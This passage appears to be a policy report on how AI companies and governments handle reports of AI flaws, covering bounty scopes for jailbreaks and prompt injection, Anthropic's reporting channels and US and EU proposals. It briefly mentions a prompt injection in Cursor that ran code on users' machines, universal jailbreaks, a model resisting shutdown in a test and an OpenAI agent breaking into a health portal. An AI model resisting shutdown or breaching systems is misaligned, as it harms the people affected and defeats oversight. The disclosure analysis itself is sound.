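Rewards were less of an obstacle than scope. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty priced AI flaws on the same scale as other bugs, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No company's top AI reward exceeded its top reward for an ordinary bug.

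Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. That works out to roughly 54 companies, or about one in five of the whole sample. Piao and colleagues didn't record how many of these safe harbors cover someone who jailbreaks a model.

### Where deployers stand

The silent group is the best available evidence about deployers, because its most typical members make generative AI applications. Many build on another company's model. In August 2025 the group included Zoom, Samsung and the code editor Cursor.

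Developers can accept and fix reports of AI flaws even when their disclosure policies don't mention AI. Cursor, whose policy didn't, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. But a researcher couldn't have known beforehand that Cursor would accept the report, and might reasonably have worked on something else.

Another 49 companies whose policies don't mention AI host those policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI flaws to their report categories. A researcher can therefore submit a prompt injection report to a company that has never decided whether to accept them. This quickly makes it possible to report AI flaws to many companies, but each company can still reject a report as out of scope.

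Some deployers did much better, which suggests that writing a usable policy doesn't require a frontier laboratory's budget. The travel companies Skyscanner and Priceline, like Google and Microsoft, were among the nine that explained their AI policies well. Skyscanner supplied sample questions for testing its AI for bias, which few model developers seem to have done. Priceline reviewed AI flaws case by case and paid for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way".

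For flaws that start in someone else's model, Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward reports to the model's developer or name the models they use and link to the developers' policies. Naming the models and linking to the policies would take almost no effort and would help outsiders work out which products share a flaw. Companies that treat their choice of model as a trade secret would presumably object.

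The study excludes ordinary businesses with a chatbot on their website, so it can't show how many of them accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggests such companies hadn't begun to address AI in their policies. An insurer with a claims chatbot is probably even further behind.

### Policies compared with incidents

Piao and colleagues also asked whether companies accept reports about the problems that actually occur. They took 1,130 incidents, up to December 2024, from the AI Incident Database and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors they studied. They then sorted these incidents using a list of AI risks developed at MIT.

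Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports of these problems as vulnerabilities. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those about misinformation, a problem it had declared "strictly out of scope" for its bounty program.

The mismatch probably looks larger than it is. The database depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot's racist answer than about a security bug that a company fixed quietly. A company can also handle offensive answers through another team. The comparison is good evidence that bounty programs don't cover most of what the public sees going wrong, but not of how well companies deal with those complaints outside the programs. Piao and colleagues ask companies to track content problems through a dedicated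 safety channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but not to include these problems in the scope of bounty programs.

The policies also lagged behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model, but no company accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies reacted faster to language models. Seven updated their AI policies in 2023, and at least 20 did so in 2024.

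### The large developers in late 2026

Anthropic now has the most elaborate set of channels, partly because it has added new ones without merging the old.

| Anthropic channel | What it takes | Who may report | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Researchers who follow its rules | Cash | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological weapons information | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent |
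| Cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing |
| Email | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |

Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published on May 7, 2026, excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations and gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promised to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days. On the day it published the policy, it also closed its older, unpaid program for security flaws and sent everyone to the bounty. This simplified reporting for people with ordinary bugs, but people with jailbreaks still had two addresses, because Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, gives a different one.

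Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules of the biological program. Accepted applicants receive free access to a copy of the latest model with its safeguards, along with a secret set of harmful questions. A jailbreak has to work across those questions, and Anthropic pays more when the answers are more detailed and accurate. The top reward was $25,000 in an earlier round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has since risen.

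Unlike the other channels, the cyber program came with published lists of what the model's safeguards should and shouldn't block, which Anthropic released for Fable 5 when it announced the program. The safeguards should stop the model from writing ransomware, for example, but not from debugging code or explaining a historical vulnerability. A reporter can compare the model's behavior with the lists, much as Cattell and colleagues wanted people to do with model cards. Anthropic also says it blocks many fairly harmless requests as a safety margin, so getting the model to answer one of them isn't necessarily a serious jailbreak. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, doesn't count, because Anthropic already publishes its system prompts.

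According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 review, OpenAI is the only other leading developer with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. It pays for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but only from people it has accepted who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It takes security bugs through its bounty program on Bugcrowd and complaints about content through a form that offers no payment. OpenAI says it objects to paying for more model flaws because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", as quoted by Piao and colleagues.

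Google still excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. Longpre and colleagues found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt-based attack, accepts three of them in the bounty, and directs content violations elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 when Google's dedicated AI program began in 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta also excludes jailbreaks and content problems. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes them too and directs people with model problems to the safety address from which Barton-Cooper received an automated reply.

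In 2025, Piao and colleagues praised nine companies, including Google and Meta, for clear policies. A company can explain clearly why it doesn't want jailbreak reports, so "proactive" in the vendor study measures how well a company explains its rules more than how much it accepts.

Microsoft was also in that group, and the evidence on its program stops at August 2025. By then it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to change how it judged reports and what it paid for them. It had a separate severity table for AI flaws and defined in plain terms the attacks it wanted reported. It has since joined Anthropic's work on a scale for cyber jailbreaks, but that doesn't show whether its own bounty program covers them.

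#### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded leading developers' safety practices since 2024, using a panel of outside experts in AI and governance. Its Summer 2026 index covered each company's bounties and approach to disclosure. In the Risk Assessment category, the panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report the grades, explain that a C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" in a company's testing and "little external input".

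These grades are weak evidence about disclosure on its own. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through several channels and Google has no proper place to report one, yet they received the same grade, presumably because the category also covers many other aspects of how companies test their models. The index is better evidence that outside experts consider all five companies mediocre or worse at involving outsiders in risk assessment.

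### Recommendations and practice

The table below compares the developers' practices with six recommendations from the consultations and their supporters. "Broad scope" means there is a place where people can report ways to make a model misbehave, whatever the harm. A year in parentheses marks older evidence.

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
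| Published channel | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted (2025) | Adopted |
| Broad scope | Partly | Partly | Not adopted | Not adopted | Unknown | Partly |
| Safe harbor for testing models | Partly (2024) | Partly | Unknown | Partly (2024) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anonymous reporting | Not adopted (2025) | Partly | Not adopted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sharing with other developers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
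| Public statistics on reports | Not adopted | Not adopted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Every developer has adopted the easiest recommendation, a published channel for reporting flaws. xAI's rating of "partly" for scope is generous, since it offers only an inbox for model problems.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy promises no legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who tests the model and writes to the email address. HackerOne published its AI safe harbor in January 2026 to remove such doubt. Four months later, the safe harbor entry in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy was still empty, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted it.

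It has become harder to tell whether Anthropic accepts anonymous reports. Its form allowed them when Longpre and colleagues surveyed it, but in its 2026 bounty rules the company tells researchers to create test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to attach their HackerOne username to their requests. A pseudonym may be enough, but someone who noticed a flaw while using Claude at work won't have used a HackerOne email address or attached a username.

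OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind get "partly" for sharing because they have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't measure its use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither the public nor officials can see how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic reports in *System Trust and Reporting* that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many flaws people reported or how many Anthropic fixed.

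### What moved the companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that outside pressure explains Anthropic's most open channel. They point out that Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak and eventually publish it, but keeps biological jailbreaks under a confidentiality agreement. Cyberattacks aren't obviously less dangerous. They argue that Anthropic treats the two differently because the US government's reported suspension of Fable 5 gave it an urgent reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks.

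The dates support them. On May 7, Anthropic's policy gave people an email address for reporting jailbreaks. By early July, after the suspension, Anthropic had a public program for these reports. Quartz reports that Anthropic announced its plan for the program together with a promise to give selected government partners earlier access to future models, so officials were part of the intended audience. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report no suspension of that model and no comparable open channel at OpenAI.

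The suspension also increased the work put into a single report. Anthropic says it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and partners including Amazon. Few people who email a safety address can expect nearly this much attention. Anthropic concluded that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Because the company was testing its own defense, outsiders should want to see the result repeated.

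The government's action probably explains why Anthropic opened a cyber program when it did, but pressure is a weaker explanation for the program's terms, which came largely from a policy Anthropic already had for ordinary bugs. That policy dates from February 2025, more than a year before Fable 5 and a month before the 34-author position paper. It invited jailbreak reports, supported researchers' right to publish security flaws once the timing was agreed, and promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

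The biological program may also be stricter because participants get money, a free model to attack and a list of dangerous questions. A company would want some confidentiality in return for those even if nobody had pressured it. This doesn't justify silence about jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, but it makes the two programs less comparable than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest.

The consultations can't have caused most of the earlier changes, which came before them. The surge that Piao and colleagues recorded began in 2023, after ChatGPT had made jailbreaks and prompt injection widely known, and much of the 2024 wave must have come before that year's October workshop. Companies were releasing AI products and needed to tell bounty hunters whether their bounty programs covered them.

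Expert advice has directly influenced some company policies. The clearest example is the broader safe harbor that OpenAI offered after seeing a draft of the 2024 safe harbor proposal. HackerOne's text is another example, at least where companies adopt it.

FLARE-AI provides a third piece of evidence of adoption, but its strength is hard to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on it, but Longpre and colleagues don't identify which developers, if any, are among the organizations that have committed to connect to it. Agreeing to receive reports also doesn't oblige a company to investigate them, answer by a deadline or warn competitors. The commitments would be much stronger evidence if a developer named FLARE-AI on its own reporting page and said what it does with the reports.

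Fear of liability may push developers to leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, as evidence that companies are concerned about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

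The episode shows that OpenAI wanted less liability. It doesn't show that any company has ignored a report to limit its liability, since an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring reports may also be poor legal strategy. The automated reply that xAI sent Barton-Cooper in October 2025 is a record that his warning arrived, and a company that had investigated could cite the investigation in its defense.

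## What governments have taken up

Governments can do what company policies cannot, such as requiring every developer to report problems or funding a database that no developer controls. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills on both. The bill that draws most on the consultations is H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced on June 18, 2026. It would create a voluntary national program for reporting AI flaws.

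### What H.R. 9333 would do

The House Science Committee approved the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered as a full replacement for the bill's text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate AI companies, would run the program in consultation with the cybersecurity agency CISA.

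NIST's director "shall seek to convene" people from industry, universities, nonprofits, standards bodies, civil society groups and federal agencies. Their tasks would include:

- defining nine related terms, including vulnerability, hazard, misuse and incident
- sorting flaws into categories, with security and safety flaws kept apart
- supporting technical standards for managing flaws
- finding ways to measure severity, so that companies know which flaws to fix first
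- speeding up the detection of flaws
- writing procedures and standard formats for reports, including automated ones
- developing norms for disclosure, including when to make a flaw public

Researchers and developers have argued about most of these questions since 2024, and the bill leaves nearly all of them open. This is sensible, because NIST can revise a severity scale much more easily than Congress can amend a law. But "seek to convene" is a weak duty, because the people NIST invites could decline. The bill also has no rule for what happens if developers and researchers can't agree on how long a flaw should stay secret.

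The duty to build a database is firmer. NIST would have to develop a system for reporting, collecting and tracking flaws that includes a national database, either new or adapted from an existing one. A university or research institution could build and maintain it. Carnegie Mellon, which houses CERT/CC, would qualify, but a commercial bounty platform apparently wouldn't. The director would also have to consider machine-readable formats and compatibility with existing systems. FLARE-AI's reports are already machine-readable, so they should be easy to import.

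The bill leaves out several things that people who report flaws need. Like the ten state bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, it has no safe harbor for researchers. Developers wouldn't have to accept reports, fix flaws or warn competitors. The bill authorizes no money and sets no date for opening the database. Its only deadline is for a report to Congress, due within three years of enactment. It also has no confidentiality rules, and a researcher with a working jailbreak for weapons advice would want to know who could read the database before submitting it.

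### A definition from the researchers

The bill does settle the meaning of "artificial intelligence flaw", in words that come almost entirely from the researchers:

| Part of the definition | Longpre and colleagues | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|
| What a flaw is | "A set of conditions or behaviors" | The same |
| What it allows | "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" | The same |
| What the policy concerns | "safety, security, or other undesirable effects" | The same |
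| Which system | "the AI system" | "an artificial intelligence system" |
| Intent and harm | Explained separately: a flaw may or may not involve either | "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm" |

The first 28 words of the two definitions are identical. The last part of the bill's version, which looks like an addition, closely follows a sentence Longpre and colleagues wrote to explain theirs. Drafters working independently would be very unlikely to arrive at this wording.

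Knight reported in Wired that members of the FLARE-AI group "consulted on" the bill, but he didn't name them or describe their advice. The announcement from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, doesn't mention any advisers. The shared wording supports Knight's account and is better evidence of influence than a list of meetings would be.

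Such a broad definition does little harm in a voluntary program, where the worst outcome is an unneeded report. The definition would be harder to defend if Congress later attached penalties to it, since a company could reasonably ask which "implicit" policies it had to obey.

Ross's announcement describes a narrower program than the text does, one for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, similar to NIST's National Vulnerability Database for software. The text doesn't limit who may report, and NIST's report to Congress would have to recommend ways for universities, nonprofits and civil society groups to share information too. NIST would have some freedom in designing the program, and if it followed the announcement, outside researchers could end up with a database that uses their definition but isn't built for their reports.

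### The bill's progress, and the one before it

The committee adopted Ross's substitute by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The House Science Committee reports a 29–0 vote on the bill itself. Three of the other nine AI bills at the same session passed 35–0, so the figures are easy to confuse.

In late November 2026 the committee's page listed no action on the bill after the committee's own vote, and there was no sign of a vote by the full House. If the House passed the bill, it would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* that the House would take up all ten before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

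A similar bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720), failed this way in 2024. The committee also approved that bill, and its co-sponsor Jay Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The bill has no recorded action after the committee approved it on September 25, 2024.

The 2024 bill would have had NIST update the National Vulnerability Database to cover AI systems and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed, according to the official title in Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The 2026 bill, whose name replaces "Incident" with "Flaw", would create a reporting program for flaws, including those that involve no security breach. It would still leave incident reporting for study, with NIST bringing people together to consider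 a process and judge whether tracking incidents is worth the cost.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the earlier bill would cost $3 million over five years, or about $600,000 a year. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) estimated that a national hub for AI incident reports would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Their hub would have had staff to follow up on credible threats, which $600,000 a year could hardly pay for. If H.R. 9333 passes and Congress funds it at the level estimated for the earlier bill, NIST could probably hold the meetings and publish a database, but it would have few people to check the reports.

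### The Defense Department proposal

In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a separate AI incident reporting program for the Department of Defense in the draft of H.R. 8800, the annual defense authorization bill. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). A designated official would track AI incidents and vulnerabilities and make sure the department dealt with them. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected reports.

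The draft defines incidents and vulnerabilities very broadly. Incidents include events in which an AI system operates outside its approved guardrails, performs materially worse, or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. Much of this would count as a hazard in FLARE-AI's terms, because no harm has to occur. Vulnerabilities include any "systemic issue" that could create a safety risk or affect a mission, whether or not an enemy could exploit it.

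The protection for people who report is weaker than these definitions suggest. Someone who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but a contractor that reported a serious fault in its own product could presumably still lose the contract because of the fault. Wiley, which advises government contractors, warns that they may become more reluctant to show the department unfinished models. The draft also offers no protection to an outside researcher who finds the same fault in a commercial version of the product.

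The full committee was due to consider the draft on June 4, 2026, and it is unclear whether the final defense act kept the program. Wiley wrote that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents or vulnerability reports at the time. NIST was already exploring guidance on AI incidents under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so some of this work could go ahead without either bill.

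### Gold Eagle

The US government has moved much faster on software bugs found by AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for them called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq.

Gold Eagle collects reports of bugs found by AI, verifies them, removes duplicates and discloses the bugs through CERT/CC's VINCE platform. It also helps decide which bugs to fix first, distributes patches and coordinates the search for new bugs. AI developers and companies that run critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. People who find bugs by traditional methods should keep using VINCE directly, and victims of a break-in should keep using the existing incident channels.

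Gold Eagle deals with vulnerabilities in software, so a jailbreak or a biased hiring tool appears to be outside its scope. The PHP bug that Calif found with GPT-5.6 Sol would have suited it better than the universal jailbreak of the same model.

One reason for the speed was alarm about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* reports that 35 House members asked the White House on May 13, 2026, for a plan to receive, verify and prioritize large numbers of such reports. The members noted that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were unpatched when Anthropic announced them on April 7. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because many vendors had presumably only just received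 the reports, but thousands of unfixed bugs are still a serious problem.

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). This was apparently the order that created Gold Eagle, and it needed no vote in Congress.

Gold Eagle could concentrate on handling more reports because software already had a disclosure process. Vendors, CERT/CC and government agencies agreed on what a vulnerability was, had numbers for each one and knew who should write the patch. NIST's program for AI flaws would have to begin by defining nine terms. This difference explains more than urgency does. Officials also treated a jailbreak as urgent in 2026, when the government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, but they dealt with it through one company and didn't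 create a clearinghouse.

Companies also have clearer legal protection when they share software vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing information about cyber threats. The law may cover participation in Gold Eagle, although lawyers were advising companies to check. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, it probably wouldn't cover a developer that warned competitors about a biased model, since bias isn't a cyber threat.

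Gold Eagle could make it harder for CERT/CC to deal with AI flaws. FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, so a surge of AI-discovered bugs could leave the same specialists less time for jailbreak reports. Gold Eagle removes duplicate and invalid reports first, which should help, but it was still starting up in late summer 2026.

### What the EU requires

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an example of rules that are beginning to require companies to report some AI incidents. The article covers high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools. Once the duty applies to its system, a provider (roughly, the developer) must report any serious incident to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the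 environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Requiring companies to report serious incidents would give national authorities information that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, but the reports would come late in the life of a flaw. A researcher who shows that a hiring tool would reject qualified applicants hasn't necessarily found a serious incident if no employer has used the tool yet. A report to a national authority also wouldn't automatically reach other companies whose systems have the same flaw.

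The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders a more direct role. The code is voluntary. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to give independent evaluators access to those models. They also agree not to retaliate against the evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbor researchers have asked for, but a company can set criteria for which evaluators it accepts. The code offers little to a job applicant or an ordinary user who notices a flaw.

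### Compulsory reports and voluntary ones

A second bill in Congress, H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make reporting mandatory for the most advanced developers. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it a week after H.R. 9333. The Commerce Department would decide which models were powerful enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to the press release printed in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

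The bill covers events that outsiders would rarely see. If thieves copy a developer's model, or an unreleased model resists being shut down during a test, only the developer may know. The developer has good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could lead to lawsuits, embarrassment or a government suspension of its product.

Croxton and colleagues argue that companies would report voluntarily under the right conditions. They would put the hub at NIST because it doesn't punish anyone. NASA plays a similar role in aviation, collecting confidential safety reports for the regulator. Reporters could reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and those who shared their own cases could see more of everyone else's. Access to competitors' reports is useful and may be enough to get companies to report near misses, but it seems much too weak an incentive to make a company admit that it has lost control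 of a dangerous model. The case for making reports of such events compulsory is strong.

But a company can report only what it knows. Zhu and colleagues point out that independent researchers find jailbreaks, biased answers and privacy leaks that a company's own teams miss. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian health statistics portal, a seven-day rule would have required a report by early September, if the breach met the bill's criteria. But the seven days would have started only when OpenAI noticed the breach, and the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department instead of the Australian government.

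Compulsory rules also need limits, or companies would have to report every wrong answer. The limits leave gaps that a voluntary system can fill. Here is where four problems would probably go under the American measures:

| Problem | Gold Eagle | H.R. 9333 (voluntary) | H.R. 9477 (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software bug found by an AI model | Yes | No | Not the bug itself |
| A jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots | No | Yes | Only if it reveals a listed danger |
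| A hiring tool biased against one ethnic group | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The theft of a frontier model | No | Only the weakness that allowed it | Yes |

In the first three cases, an outsider may know about the problem before the developer does. Rejected applicants and researchers have no legal duty to report anything, and it would be strange to create one. They need a form they can find, protection from retaliation and some confidence that a person will read their reports. H.R. 9333 would help with the form and perhaps, if Congress provides the money, with hiring people to read the reports.

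Outside reports could also make compulsory reporting work better. Deadlines in both Moran's bill and Article 73 depend on when the company learns of a problem, so a dated report from a researcher could start the countdown. A company might then make its reporting channel harder to find to avoid receiving such reports. The simplest remedy would be to require developers to accept and record outside reports. H.R. 9333 has no such requirement, and Moran's press release doesn't mention one.
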